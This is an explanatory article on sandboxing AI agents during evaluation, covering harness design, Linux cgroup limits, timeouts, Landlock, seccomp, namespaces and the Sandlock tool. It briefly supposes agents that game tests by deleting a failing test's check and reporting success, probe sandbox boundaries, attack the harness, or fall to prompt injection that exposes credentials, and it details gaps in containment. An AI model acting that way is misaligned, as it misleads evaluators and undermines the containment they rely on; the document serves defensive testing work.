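# Running AI agents in resource-limited sandboxes as a complement to evaluating their behaviour

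## What is an isolated agent run, and how does it differ from an evaluation?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as shell commands (text instructions to an operating system), and reading the results. The commands run on a computer, so a mistake or a bad choice can delete files, exhaust the machine's memory or disturb unrelated systems. People who test agents deal with this in two ways. Isolation means enforcing limits on what a run can use, read, change or contact, whatever the agent tries to do. Behavioural evaluation, or evaluation for short, means running the agent on chosen tasks and judging its capability or conduct from what it does. The two are easy to confuse because a single test often involves both and the same software often handles them.

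### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition from the software developer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool here is a program that the model can request by name, such as one that runs a shell command. The loop is ordinary software, which developers call the harness. It passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results.

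Suppose someone hands a coding agent a small software project in which one test fails, and asks it to repair the fault. (A test in this sense is a short program that runs part of the project and checks the answer.) One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness assembles a list of messages, containing general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the request itself, and sends the list to the model.
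2. The model returns a piece of text that proposes a command: run the tests. So far nothing has happened to the project.
3. The harness parses the text, recognises a request for the shell tool and passes the command on to the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent's commands and code execute.
4. The sandbox executes the command. The test fails, and the output names the function that gave the wrong answer.
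5. The harness adds that output to the list and sends the longer list back to the model.

On the next turn the model might request the file containing the function, then propose an edit, then request another test run. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches its step limit. Pirch and colleagues write the whole procedure as a sixteen-line algorithm.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses "harness" for the software that supplies the loop and execution logic of Codex, the company's coding agent. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly, to include memory, permissions and logging, and say that the concept has no closed definition yet. The narrower sense is enough here. Zhou, Chai and colleagues also note that production harnesses limit the number of steps, the cost and the running time, because a bare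 loop can run indefinitely.

### Where each part runs

The model contributes only text to the repair. Only step 4 acts on the project, so it is the only step that strictly needs a sandbox, and the model and the harness usually run outside it.

One good example is Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models. According to *Sandboxing*, a page of AISI's documentation for Inspect, a tool's code runs in the main evaluation process, alongside the harness. Only the work that this code explicitly requests through a function called `sandbox()` runs in the sandbox. The sandbox is typically a container, which is a set of processes that has its own restricted view of the system but shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the host. The host is the machine and operating system on which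 the sandbox runs. The boundary separates what the sandbox permits from everything outside it.

One of the documentation's sample configurations gives the container one processor, half a gigabyte of memory and no network access. The network block covers only the processes inside the container, so an agent tested this way may still be online.

| Part of the run | Where it runs | Does the container's network block apply? |
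| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Usually the model provider's servers | No |
| The harness and the code of each tool | The evaluation process | No |
| Commands requested through `sandbox()` | The container | Yes |
| A web-search tool, if the agent has one | Outside the container | No |
| Grading code | The evaluation process | Only to commands it sends into the container |

Separating the harness from the sandbox matters most because of credentials. The harness needs a key to call the model, and the agent may need passwords or access tokens for code repositories and other services. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) explains that the company first built its hosted agent service with everything in one container. The code that Claude generated ran beside the credentials, so to expose them, a prompt injection (text planted in material the agent reads, which the model then treats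 as an instruction) only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions but decided not to rely on that, because it would mean assuming limits on what a model can do with a restricted token, and models keep improving. Instead it moved the harness out of the container and made the tokens unreachable from the sandbox. An agent can still send its changes to a code repository, for example, because the setup procedure connects the repository in advance and the agent never handles the token.

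Anthropic also changed the design because the old one lost the session record when a container failed, and engineers could not tell a bug in the harness from a lost network packet or a dead container. The new design keeps the record outside the container. This matters for evaluations too, because an agent's commands might be able to alter a log stored inside the sandbox.

The separation also gives the tester one place to control what enters the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) says that Inspect issues the commands from outside, and that everything that happens inside is something Inspect has allowed and initiated. The separation limits the routes across the sandbox boundary but does not remove them, because software outside still has to receive and process the results. AISI notes that a sandboxed agent could use this return path to attack Inspect's own code.

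Many agents don't follow this design. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* observes that harnesses often run in the same container as the files they work on. Coding products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI are complete programs with their own loop, so a tester who wants to test them as people use them has to decide where to run the whole program. AISI's *Agent Bridge* documents two options. One runs the agent and its tools inside Inspect's own process, where it can reach any files and network connections the host has, and AISI warns against using it with adversarial models. The other runs the program inside the sandbox and relays its model calls through a proxy.

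Even with the second option, some tools, including web search and certain forms of code execution, run on the model provider's servers. An agent that requests one reaches the network regardless of the sandbox's rules, so Inspect withholds these tools unless the tester grants them. "The agent ran in a sandbox" could therefore mean that only the commands ran there or that the whole harness did, and neither meaning specifies what the model could reach by other routes.

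### Two questions about the same run

Isolation is meant to limit what a run could affect at worst. That limit depends on how the tester configured the boundary and whether the software enforcing it is sound. It shouldn't depend on the agent choosing to behave well. The worst case includes effects that outlast the run. AISI warns that an agent with write access to even one directory on the host could change the settings that govern later runs.

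An evaluation measures what a particular agent does, how often and how well. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) gives the standard vocabulary. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript is the complete record of the trial, while the outcome is the final state of the environment. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the transcript or outcome. In Anthropic's example, a travel agent announces in the transcript that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For coding agents, graders usually run tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software faults, counts a repair as successful only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

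An evaluation measures how often an agent succeeds because a model's output varies between trials. If an agent succeeds in 75% of trials, and the trials are independent, the probability that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. The probability that it succeeds at least once in three trials is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A programmer who can discard bad attempts cares about getting at least one success, while a company whose customers each use the agent once cares more about repeated success. Such frequencies don't determine whether a run is isolated, because a single route across the sandbox boundary means it isn't, however rarely agents take it.

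The two answers can come apart completely, even in a job as small as the failing test.

A coding agent running in a container with no network, no credentials and a disposable copy of the project might delete the check inside a failing test instead of repairing the fault. The test then passes whatever the function returns, and the agent reports success. The isolation has worked as intended, and the damage disappears with the container, but the agent has still behaved badly. A grader that only reruns the altered test will record a success, so the evaluator has to run an untouched copy of the test or read the transcript to detect the problem.

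Inspect's `local` setting runs commands directly on the evaluator's machine, as the current user, with no sandbox. Suppose the agent runs this way, reads the error message, corrects one line, reruns the tests and stops. An evaluator would find no fault in its behaviour, but every command had the user's own access, which on a typical developer's machine might include saved passwords, other projects and a connection to the company's servers. The run was harmless because of what the agent chose to do that time, and nothing would have blocked a different choice.

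Anthropic stresses that an evaluation of "an agent" scores the model and the harness working together. Changing the harness may change the result even if the model stays the same. The sandbox's limits can also affect the score by making a task slower or impossible, though testers normally set those limits for safety and not as part of what they are measuring.

### Where the ideas come from

Both questions are older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer running someone else's program, the "service", on his own data. Computer scientists already knew well enough how to stop the service from accessing data the customer had not granted it. Lampson argued that the service could still harm the customer in two ways, by not performing as advertised or by leaking his data to the service's owner.

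Lampson set the first problem aside because he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program. That problem at least leaves evidence in the form of wrong outputs, while a leak generally leaves no sign. He thought technical safeguards could prevent leaks. This is an early version of the division between evaluation and isolation, but an imperfect one, because Lampson worried about information getting out, while someone testing an agent also worries about what the agent might change or break.

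Two of Lampson's points apply directly to agent runs. First, confinement is a constraint on a program while it runs, not a property of the program, so the same coding agent can be confined on Monday and unconfined on Tuesday without changing. Second, perfect confinement is impractical. Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program, but a program can hardly do useful work without calling the operating system. His weaker rule lets it call programs that the customer trusts, and requires the customer to confine any others it calls. This always leaves some trusted software, which in an agent run includes the host's kernel and the harness. Even then, Lampson noted, information can leak through channels that nobody designed for communication, such as a program's effect on system load, and a customer may have to settle for limiting how much leaks.

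Two years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for protection. The most relevant here is least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should have only the privileges needed to complete the job. They recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. That fits agents well, since in 2025 AISI gave accidental damage to infrastructure as its primary current concern in testing them. The coding agent needs the project's files and a way to run the tests, but it does not need access to anyone's email.

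Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why nobody should expect proof that a boundary is complete. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so a designer can prove that a system meets it only by showing that they have anticipated every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings to designers because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws.

### When the program chooses its own next step

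Lampson's service was a fixed piece of code that could have been certified in advance, though laboriously, whereas the coding agent's sequence of commands does not exist until the run produces it. Pirch and colleagues note that this is true even when users give agents written procedures, called "skills". The model chooses which tools to run at the time, and the same procedure can lead to different commands depending on the context, the model and the task. They conclude that the model should be compared to an untrusted computer user, where the operating system has to withstand whatever the user types.

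On this view, instructions are no substitute for limits. A tester can instruct the agent not to edit the test files, or can make those files impossible to change from inside the sandbox. The file permission applies to every command, while the instruction works only if the model follows it, and later text in the conversation may override it. Testers can use an evaluation to measure how well the agent follows the instruction.

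Least privilege also becomes harder to apply, because it depends on knowing what the job requires. AISI found it hard to predict which tools an agent would need, how skilled it would be and whether it would pursue goals of its own. Repairing the failing test might require a missing software library, and fetching one normally takes a network connection. Refusing the connection may make an honest repair impossible, but granting it widens what the run can affect. Lampson had already conceded that a program that works when free may stop working when confined.

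Arguably, the biggest change is what happens after the sandbox blocks an action. An ordinary program that cannot open a locked file usually stops or follows a branch its programmer wrote in advance. Inspect returns expected errors, such as a denied permission or an expired time limit, to the model so that it can try to recover. Testers usually want this, as when the coding agent finds that it cannot write to one directory and uses another. But the agent can also treat the sandbox's boundary as an obstacle to passing a test, and try a different command on every remaining turn of the loop.

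## How are processor time, memory and running time limited?

Every command an agent tries uses some processor time, memory and disk, and every turn of the loop costs money at the model provider. An agent that keeps retrying can exhaust any of these without accessing a forbidden file. The host's kernel measures and limits what the processes in the sandbox use, while the harness counts and limits the turns, tokens and money spent on the model. A tester usually needs both, because the kernel doesn't count tokens and the harness doesn't measure how much memory a test suite uses.

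### One allowance for a group of processes

Linux limits processor time and memory with control groups, or cgroups, which are sets of processes that share one allowance. Container software uses cgroups to apply its limits, including the one processor and half a gigabyte of memory in Inspect's sample configuration. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) sets out the rules for the current version.

Groups form a tree, and every process belongs to exactly one group. A new process starts in the same group as the process that created it. If the coding agent runs a test suite and the suite launches eight workers, all eight share an allowance with the shell that started them. A limit on a group also applies to every group below it. Settings lower down can tighten that limit but can't loosen it.

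Each limit is a value in a file, and the default is "max", which means no limit. Unless someone changes it, a runaway test suite can use all the resources the host has.

The file `cpu.max` limits processor time with two numbers in microseconds, a quota and a period. The setting "25000 100000" lets the group's processes run for a combined 25 milliseconds in every 100, which is a quarter of one core. Once they have used the quota, the kernel pauses them until the next period begins.

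A calculation that needs one full second of processor time runs for 25 milliseconds, waits for 75, and repeats. It needs 40 periods and finishes after about 3.9 seconds. Splitting the work over four cores barely helps, because the four threads use up the quota in 6.25 milliseconds and then all wait for the remaining 93.75 milliseconds of each period. To allow two full cores, the tester would write "200000 100000".

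Sammartino and Pasquini (2026) give this quarter-core setting as an example in *HAVE*, a system that runs known attacks against an organisation's own machines to measure how often they succeed. Its "agent" is an ordinary background program with no language model, but the cap works the same way for any process. For industrial machines, Sammartino and Pasquini give 0.15 as the typical share, which they say reserves 85% of processor capacity for the control software. That figure is right for a single-core machine, but the quota is a share of one core, so on a four-core machine the program could use less than 4% of the total.

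Sammartino and Pasquini also write the cap as a bound that holds in every period. The Linux kernel documentation's *CFS Bandwidth Control* describes a slightly looser limit. The kernel hands the quota to the cores in slices of 5 milliseconds by default, and a small unused remainder, typically up to 1 millisecond per core, can carry over into a later period. Brief overshoots are therefore possible, but the average still holds over a longer stretch, and the overshoots hardly matter for an agent test.

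More importantly, a cap does not reserve resources for a container. Linux allows the limits of neighbouring groups to add up to more than the machine has, and Inspect's defaults can lead to this. According to AISI, the Docker setup runs up to twice as many sandboxes in parallel as there are processors. On a 16-processor machine, 32 containers capped at one processor each could try to use twice the available processor time, which would slow them all down.

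When processor caps are nested, a group can stall with quota left over because its parent group has spent its own. According to a change to the kernel's documentation proposed on Patchew in July 2026, processor caps at several levels all apply at once, so their combined effect may be worse than that of any single cap. For memory and disk traffic, only the strictest limit on the group or any group above it applies.

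Pausing a process frees the processor for others, but it doesn't free the memory the process holds. Cgroups therefore have a soft memory limit and a hard one.

Above the soft limit, `memory.high`, the kernel slows the group's processes and tries to reclaim memory from them, for example by dropping cached copies of files. It never kills a process for exceeding this limit, and in extreme conditions memory use can keep rising. Heo recommends the soft limit when a separate program monitors the group and can grant it more memory or end the job.

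`memory.max` sets a hard limit on the group's memory use. If usage reaches the limit and the kernel can't free enough memory, its out-of-memory killer ends a process in the group. By default it may leave the others running, so a test suite might lose one worker, carry on, and report a confusing failure. Another setting makes the kernel kill either every process in the group or none. The kernel also counts these kills, so a tester can distinguish a repair that was wrong from one that ran out of memory.

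Besides the programs' own data, the meter counts cached files, network buffers, some of the kernel's records, and files that a program stores in a memory-backed filesystem. Heo concedes that the accounting is "not completely water-tight". Swap space, the part of the disk that the kernel uses as overflow for memory, has a separate limit.

The `pids.max` setting limits the number of processes. It is separate from the memory limit because, as Heo notes, a fork bomb (a program that keeps starting copies of itself) is likely to use up the available process numbers before it reaches a memory limit. Once the process limit is reached, the kernel blocks new processes but lets existing ones continue. Threads count towards the total, so a legitimate test suite that runs many tests in parallel can also reach the limit.

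**Disk traffic and disk space.** The setting `io.max` limits a group's reads and writes on a given disk, in bytes or operations per second. The kernel delays requests that exceed the limit. This protects other runs that use the same disk, but it doesn't stop the disk from filling up. At 2 mebibytes per second, a run can still write about 7 gibibytes in an hour. Linux also often writes data to disk some time after a program hands it over. On filesystems without the necessary support, the kernel charges these late writes to the root of the tree, where the group's limit doesn't apply.

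Limiting how much a sandbox stores requires a disk quota, which the filesystem or container platform provides. A filesystem quota blocks any write that would exceed it. Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, instead checks usage at intervals and shuts down a sandbox that has exceeded its limit. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives a sample Kubernetes sandbox with one processor, 1 gibibyte of memory and 512 mebibytes of temporary storage.

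### Why limits on single processes are not enough

Unix systems had resource limits long before cgroups, and Linux still has them. Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)* describes a soft limit for each resource, which the kernel enforces, and a hard limit. According to GNU's *Limiting Resource Usage*, a process can generally raise its own soft limit up to the hard limit, which only an administrator can raise.

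Most of these limits apply to each process separately. A child process inherits its parent's limits, but its usage is counted from zero. If the limit is one gigabyte of memory and a program starts ten children, the eleven processes can together use eleven gigabytes. Ten children limited to 60 processor seconds each can use 600 seconds in total. The file-size limit applies to each file, so a program can still fill the disk with many small files.

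The limit on the number of processes instead counts all the processes that belong to one user account. But the kernel doesn't enforce it for root, and programs in containers often run as root. The limit on physical memory has had no effect since Linux 2.4.30. The memory limit that does work restricts address space, but many programs reserve far more address space than they use.

The older per-process limits are still useful. They can end a command after a fixed number of processor seconds, whereas `cpu.max` restricts only the rate of processor use. A program that reaches its address-space limit also normally gets an error it can report, so the agent learns more than it would from a sudden kill.

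### Timeouts

Neither kind of processor limit stops a program that waits forever for a server's reply, because waiting uses almost no processor time. An endless loop under `cpu.max` also keeps running, at a quarter of the speed. Testers stop both with a wall-clock timeout, which counts elapsed time.

To end a command, the harness has to end every process the command started. Suppose the coding agent's test command starts a small web server in the background and then hangs. If the harness kills only the shell, the server keeps running and using memory. It may also block the next test run by occupying the same network port, and it could change files while the grader inspects them.

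Listing the processes and killing them one at a time is unreliable, because one of them may start another after the harness has made its list. Writing "1" to a cgroup's `cgroup.kill` file avoids this by killing every process in the group and in all the groups below it, including any that start during the kill. Another file shows whether any live process remains, so the harness can check before grading. Shutting down the container also ends all its processes, but discards the state that the agent's next command would need.

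According to AISI's documentation, Inspect's function for running a command allows up to two retries after a timeout by default, because container services can be unreliable. A retry may repeat changes that the first attempt already made, such as appending a line to a file. Developers can turn retries off for commands where this matters.

### Limits in the harness

Cgroups don't limit the model, which normally runs on someone else's servers, so the harness has to limit that part of the run. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* gives example values for Inspect but warns that they are only illustrative and that suitable values depend on the task.

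| Limit | Example | What it counts | When Inspect checks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command timeout | 3 minutes | Elapsed time of one shell command | While the command runs |
| Time | 15 minutes | Elapsed time of the whole attempt | Throughout |
| Working time | 10 minutes | Elapsed time minus waiting, such as for a busy model provider | At intervals, for example at model calls |
| Messages | 30 | All messages in the conversation | At model calls and when the conversation changes |
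| Turns | 300 | Responses from the model | After each response |
| Tokens | About 500,000 | Text the model reads and writes | At model calls |
| Cost | $2.00 | Tokens multiplied by the model's prices | At model calls |

The command timeout keeps one bad command from using up the whole attempt's time. The others stop an agent that is stuck on a task it has no realistic chance of finishing.

Providers measure and bill the use of their models in tokens, which are fragments of text. An agent can reach a token limit sooner than expected because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model on every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 6,000 on the third. By the 22nd turn it has read 506,000 tokens in total, although the conversation is only 44,000 tokens long. Inspect therefore lets a tester count only the tokens the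 model writes, or give less weight to the ones it reads.

Since Inspect checks tokens and cost at model calls, these limits can't interrupt a command that is already running, and a single long response can exceed them. The working-time limit has a larger gap, because it may leave out background processes in the sandbox and commands that a sandboxed agent runs on its own. An attempt can therefore last much longer than its working limit, and UK AISI advises testers always to set an ordinary time limit as well. If a second model monitors the agent or approves its actions, Inspect reports the cost of those calls but doesn't count it towards the cost limit.

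The harness also needs protection, because it usually runs outside the container and isn't covered by the container's memory limit. A command that prints gigabytes of text could exhaust the evaluation process's memory. By default, Inspect keeps at most 10 megabytes of a command's output and won't read files over 100 megabytes. Inspect's built-in sandboxes drop the beginning of any output over the limit without raising an error, and the command still counts as successful. A grader that expects complete output could therefore misread what is left.

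When an attempt reaches a limit, Inspect stops it and scores whatever exists at that point, nearly always as incorrect. If one agent has called another as a tool and only the helper reaches its limit, Inspect sends a message to the main agent and lets the attempt continue. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that this kind of rule is easy to get wrong, since version 0.3.287, released on 31 October, fixed a fault in which an agent running inside the sandbox could reach its own limit and end the whole attempt.

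Other agent software has similar controls. Docker's *Budget* describes limits on spending, tokens or working time. A run that exceeds a limit stops with a message identifying which one. As with cgroups, there is no limit by default.

### How much agents use

To choose a sensible cap, a tester needs to know what a normal run consumes. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this over 144 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on real software faults from the SWE-rebench collection. The agent used the model GLM-4.7-Flash in 111 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other 33, which covered a subset of the same tasks. Each run had its own container with no resource limits, and the researchers sampled processor and memory use once a second.

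Processor use averaged 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM, both below the quarter-core cap that "25000 100000" would have set. But peaks exceeded 175%, and the cap would have slowed the runs during those peaks, which typically occur when an agent is running tests.

Memory use was far more uneven. Claude Code itself used a steady 185 megabytes or so, but commands such as test runs and software installation raised the total to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, often for only a second or two. In the Haiku runs, 98.5% of the memory bursts happened during tool calls, which took up 28.5% of the time. The pattern was weaker with GLM, where 67.3% of the bursts happened during tool calls, which took up 35.8% of the time.

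The most extreme case was a repair to pydicom, a library for medical images. Memory use peaked at 4,060 megabytes and averaged 264, a ratio of 15.4 to 1. No fixed cap suits such a run. A cap at the peak leaves more than 90% of the reserved memory idle for almost the whole run, while a cap near the average makes the kernel kill the tests as soon as they start. The half-gigabyte limit in Inspect's sample configuration is about an eighth of this repair's peak.

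Zheng and colleagues list the 15.4 ratio among their main findings and compare it with typical ratios for other cloud software, such as 2 to 3 for small web services. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares the worst of 144 agent runs with ordinary values for everything else. The spread between tasks is better evidence. Peak memory ranged from 197 megabytes to 4 gigabytes and barely correlated with the number of conversation rounds, so a tester couldn't have predicted the peak from the length of the conversation.

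Inspect allows each task to have its own memory cap. Zheng and colleagues doubt that past runs are a good guide to setting one, because an agent may solve the same task differently each time. When they ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. This is weak evidence about memory use, because it covers only one task and the figures are running times.

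Their data on retries give a better reason for caution. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and in one case 56 times. Memory use sometimes grew over these repeats, by up to 502 megabytes, so a memory cap that was adequate for the first attempt might kill a later one.

A kill was also disruptive in this setup because the harness ran inside the container. If the kernel kills the harness, the conversation so far is lost, and restarting is slow. Starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of total task time. When the harness runs outside the container, as it usually does with Inspect, the agent loses only the command and can try something smaller.

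Zheng and colleagues built a prototype that gives each shell command its own cgroup inside the agent's cgroup. When memory runs short, the prototype slows or freezes low-priority work before killing anything. The agent can declare in advance that a command will need a lot of memory. If the kernel kills the command anyway, the agent gets a plain-language explanation and a suggestion to reduce the scope.

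A test of the slowing mechanism replayed three recorded memory traces at 50 times normal speed, on a machine with 1,100 megabytes available for about 1,233 megabytes of peak demand. Without the prototype, the kernel killed one of the three. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority run took only 2.8% longer. In a second test with slightly more memory, the prototype cut that run's 95th-percentile delay when requesting memory by 29%. These results are promising for the kernel side of the design, but they leave the cooperative half untested, because a replayed trace can't respond to an explanation by choosing a smaller test. A tester who doesn't trust the agent would still need a fixed outer cap, because a limit that relies on the agent's own declarations doesn't isolate it.

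### Harms that the limits prevent, and cheap ones

| Harm | Main limits | What can still happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The host runs out of memory and crashes | Hard memory limit | Many runs, each within its limit, exhaust the host together |
| The host can't start new processes | Process limit | An honest parallel job fails |
| Neighbouring runs starve | Processor quota, disk-traffic limit | Everything slows when the caps add up to more than the machine has |
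| The host's disk fills up | Disk quota | The agent can't save legitimate work |
| The model bill runs away | Token and cost limits | One response overshoots, or a monitor's calls add to the bill |
| The agent searches endlessly | Time and turn limits | It spends its whole allowance on a hopeless approach |

All of these harms come from an agent doing or using too much. Podala Narasimha classes them as cascading or runaway action, one of ten threats from agents that manage Kubernetes systems. For example, an agent might try to fix a service by restarting it over and over. Caps on budgets and on the rate of actions suit this problem well.

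Another threat on the same list is an agent that uses a legitimate tool with a harmful argument, such as setting the number of running copies of a live service to zero. That one short request can shut the service down for every customer. Measurements by Zheng and colleagues suggest that such an action would use little memory. Commands that looked through files raised memory by 4.5 megabytes on average, and commands to Git, the standard tool for recording and sharing code changes, raised it by 13.5. Among Haiku's test runs, the top 5% added 518 megabytes or more. An agent that reads a password file or uploads sabotaged code would probably use less memory than one that honestly checks its own repair, so tightening the memory caps would stop the honest work first.

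## How is access to files, commands and the network limited?

Resource caps don't restrict which files, system functions and network destinations a run can reach, so a tester has to limit those separately. To open a file or send data over a network, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel for one specific operation. Most of these limits work by having the kernel refuse some of those calls. Linux has several ways of deciding which calls to refuse, and most sandboxes combine them.

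### The mechanisms in Linux

According to Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a shared system resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own copy of it. Linux has eight types, including one each for mounted filesystems, process numbers, user accounts and the network. Suppose the tester runs the coding agent in its own mount namespace, with only the project and the system's programs mounted there. A command that tries to read the user's saved passwords fails because the file containing them doesn't exist in that namespace.

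*GlucoAgent* (2026), a system in which an agent forecasts blood glucose, runs each of the agent's programs in a sandbox using bubblewrap, a small Linux utility. The sandbox separates every type of namespace and builds the visible filesystem from scratch. The agent's programs can see one case file, a scratch directory, a fixed version of Python and the basic system files. The correct answers, the evaluation harness and all credentials are absent. This protects the host, and it also protects the score because the agent can't copy the answers.

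Landlock attaches rules to a process and leaves the file tree unchanged. In the example in *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), a process may read and execute anything under `/usr`, the directory that holds most installed programs, but the kernel stops it from reading elsewhere or writing anywhere. Setting this up requires no administrator rights. Every process it starts afterwards inherits the rules, and a process can add restrictions but never remove them. If the agent's shell starts a test runner and the test runner starts a compiler, all three have the same limits.

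Landlock denies only the kinds of action that its rules list, and older kernels don't recognise some kinds. Restrictions on UDP, one of the two main protocols for internet traffic, need version 10 of the Landlock interface. Salaün recommends that developers drop whatever the running kernel doesn't support and enforce the rest. That makes sense for an application that has to run on many different machines, but for a tester it risks a misconfiguration that leaves the boundary looser than its operators believe. Landlock also doesn't cover files that the process opened before the rules took effect, and it can't yet restrict some file operations, such as looking up a file's size.

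Seccomp filters system calls. Based on a call's number and raw arguments, a filter can allow the call, log it, return an error, kill the process, or pass the decision to another program. A tester could use one to refuse every call that mounts a filesystem, which a test suite rarely needs. But seccomp can't let a program read one file and not another, because the filter sees only the memory address where a file's name is stored and can't look up the name. Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* presents this as a protection, because a program could otherwise change the name between the check and its use. Filtering is meant to reduce how much of the kernel's code, and therefore how many of its flaws, a program can reach, and the same page warns that it "isn't a sandbox".

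Removing the network is the simplest of these measures. A network namespace has its own devices, routing tables and firewall rules (Linux man-pages, *network_namespaces(7)*). A new one has no link to the outside, so a command that tries to download a package fails even without a firewall rule to block it. If the task needs a connection, the tester can add a pair of virtual network devices that work like a pipe between two namespaces. Programs on one machine can also communicate through special files called sockets, and the agent's access to those depends on which files it can reach.

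### A specification with four clauses

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, trained a language model to do file-handling tasks through shell commands, which meant executing a large number of unreviewed commands. In their formal specification of the sandbox, P is the process that executes a command and all its descendants, W is the task's workspace, R is a fixed list of system paths, and T is a time limit, set to 10 seconds in their experiments.

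| Clause | Meaning | What enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| writes(P) ⊆ W | The command changes files only in the workspace | Landlock |
| reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R | It reads only the workspace and the listed system paths | Landlock |
| net(P) = ∅ | It has no network | A new, empty network namespace |
| wall(P) ≤ T | It ends within the time limit | A watchdog in the parent process |

The order of the set-up ensures that the restrictions are in place and permanent before any of the model's text executes. A launcher first starts a process in new user and network namespaces. That process gives up the ability to gain privileges, installs the Landlock rules, moves to the workspace and only then runs the agent's command. The watchdog stays outside the sandbox and kills the whole session when the time limit expires.

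None of this needs Docker or an administrator account. Creating a network namespace normally takes administrator rights, but since Linux 3.8 any process has been able to create a user namespace and hold those rights inside it. However, the extra rights expose more of the kernel's code to the sandboxed program. The newest version of Landlock adds rules that restrict which namespaces and rights a sandboxed process may use.

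The specification's four clauses limit where a command can act but not how much it can do there, so a command could still delete everything in W, fill the disk or start thousands of processes. Su and Wen cover part of this gap with a filter that rejects commands whose text matches known patterns for recursive deletion or fork bombs, and their guarantees apply only to commands that pass it. This is the weakest part of the design. A process limit in a control group would stop a fork bomb however the agent wrote it, and a disposable copy of the workspace would make deletion harmless.

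### Lists of permitted commands

Many harnesses restrict commands by name or type. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a system whose main agent creates helper agents, one tool blocks shell operations such as file deletion and permission changes. Such rules are easy to read and write, but a command's name doesn't determine its effects.

Coding agents routinely run tests, and a test runner executes whatever code the project contains, including code the agent has changed. A list of allowed command names that includes the test runner therefore indirectly allows almost any program the agent can write. Su and Wen's Landlock rules also let the agent execute files it has just created in W, but in their design this is harmless to the rest of the machine, because a new script has the same limits as everything else in P, whatever its name. Name lists can also be too strict. A ban on deletion stops an agent from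 removing its own temporary files, even though deleting them is harmless in a disposable workspace.

Where the check runs also matters. In all four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so a fault in handling that text could undermine the check too. Landlock keeps its rules in the kernel, where the restricted process can't edit them.

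Name lists are still useful for tidiness and for approval prompts. A user may want the harness to ask before the agent publishes code but not before it lists a directory. A list of names is good enough for this if the agent isn't trying to get around the rule.

Problems start when a product combines a list of allowed command names with a sandbox and people assume the list is as strong as the sandbox. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes such a combination. The operating system confines sandboxed shell commands and their child processes, but the built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead, and some helper programs run with the user's full access. Claude can also retry a command outside the sandbox if the user approves. If an existing rule already allows the command, Claude can do this without a prompt, so the list determines whether the command is contained.

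### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the kernel mechanisms in one tool for developers' machines. The tool is designed to confine each command without administrator rights or a noticeable delay. Its rule is to make each decision as early as it can do so reliably.

Sandlock fixes some limits before a command starts, such as which directories it may read and which system calls it may not make. It turns these into Landlock and seccomp rules, which the kernel enforces on its own. Other decisions depend on details known only while the command runs, such as the address it tries to contact. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor process outside the sandbox. To check a network connection, the supervisor copies the requested address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself, so a later change to the original has no effect. If neither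 the kernel rules nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock denies the request. It also won't start on a kernel that lacks the Landlock features it needs, which is better for a tester than running with only some of the limits enforced.

Sandlock can also tighten its rules during a run. Installing a project's libraries needs a network connection, but running its tests usually doesn't, so the supervisor can withdraw network access when it detects the test runner starting. It identifies the test runner by the command's name, which Wang and Zheng call a signal and "not a containment boundary". If the supervisor misses the signal, the original limits still hold.

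They measured the overhead on a workstation with a six-core laptop processor. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds under Sandlock, 5 more than without it, and about 260 milliseconds under Docker, roughly 44 times as long as under Sandlock. The Redis database handled 75,200 writes a second under Sandlock, 75,500 without it, and about 76% of the unconfined rate under Docker. The supervisor adds more overhead to network traffic that it has to check. A small message and its reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20, but the extra time is negligible next to a call to a language model.

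The start-up comparison somewhat overstates Sandlock's advantage for agent tests. It assumes that Docker starts a new container for every command, whereas an evaluation usually keeps one container for the whole attempt. Over 100 commands, Sandlock would add about 0.6 seconds in total and a new container each time would add about 26 seconds, but a single container would add only 260 milliseconds.

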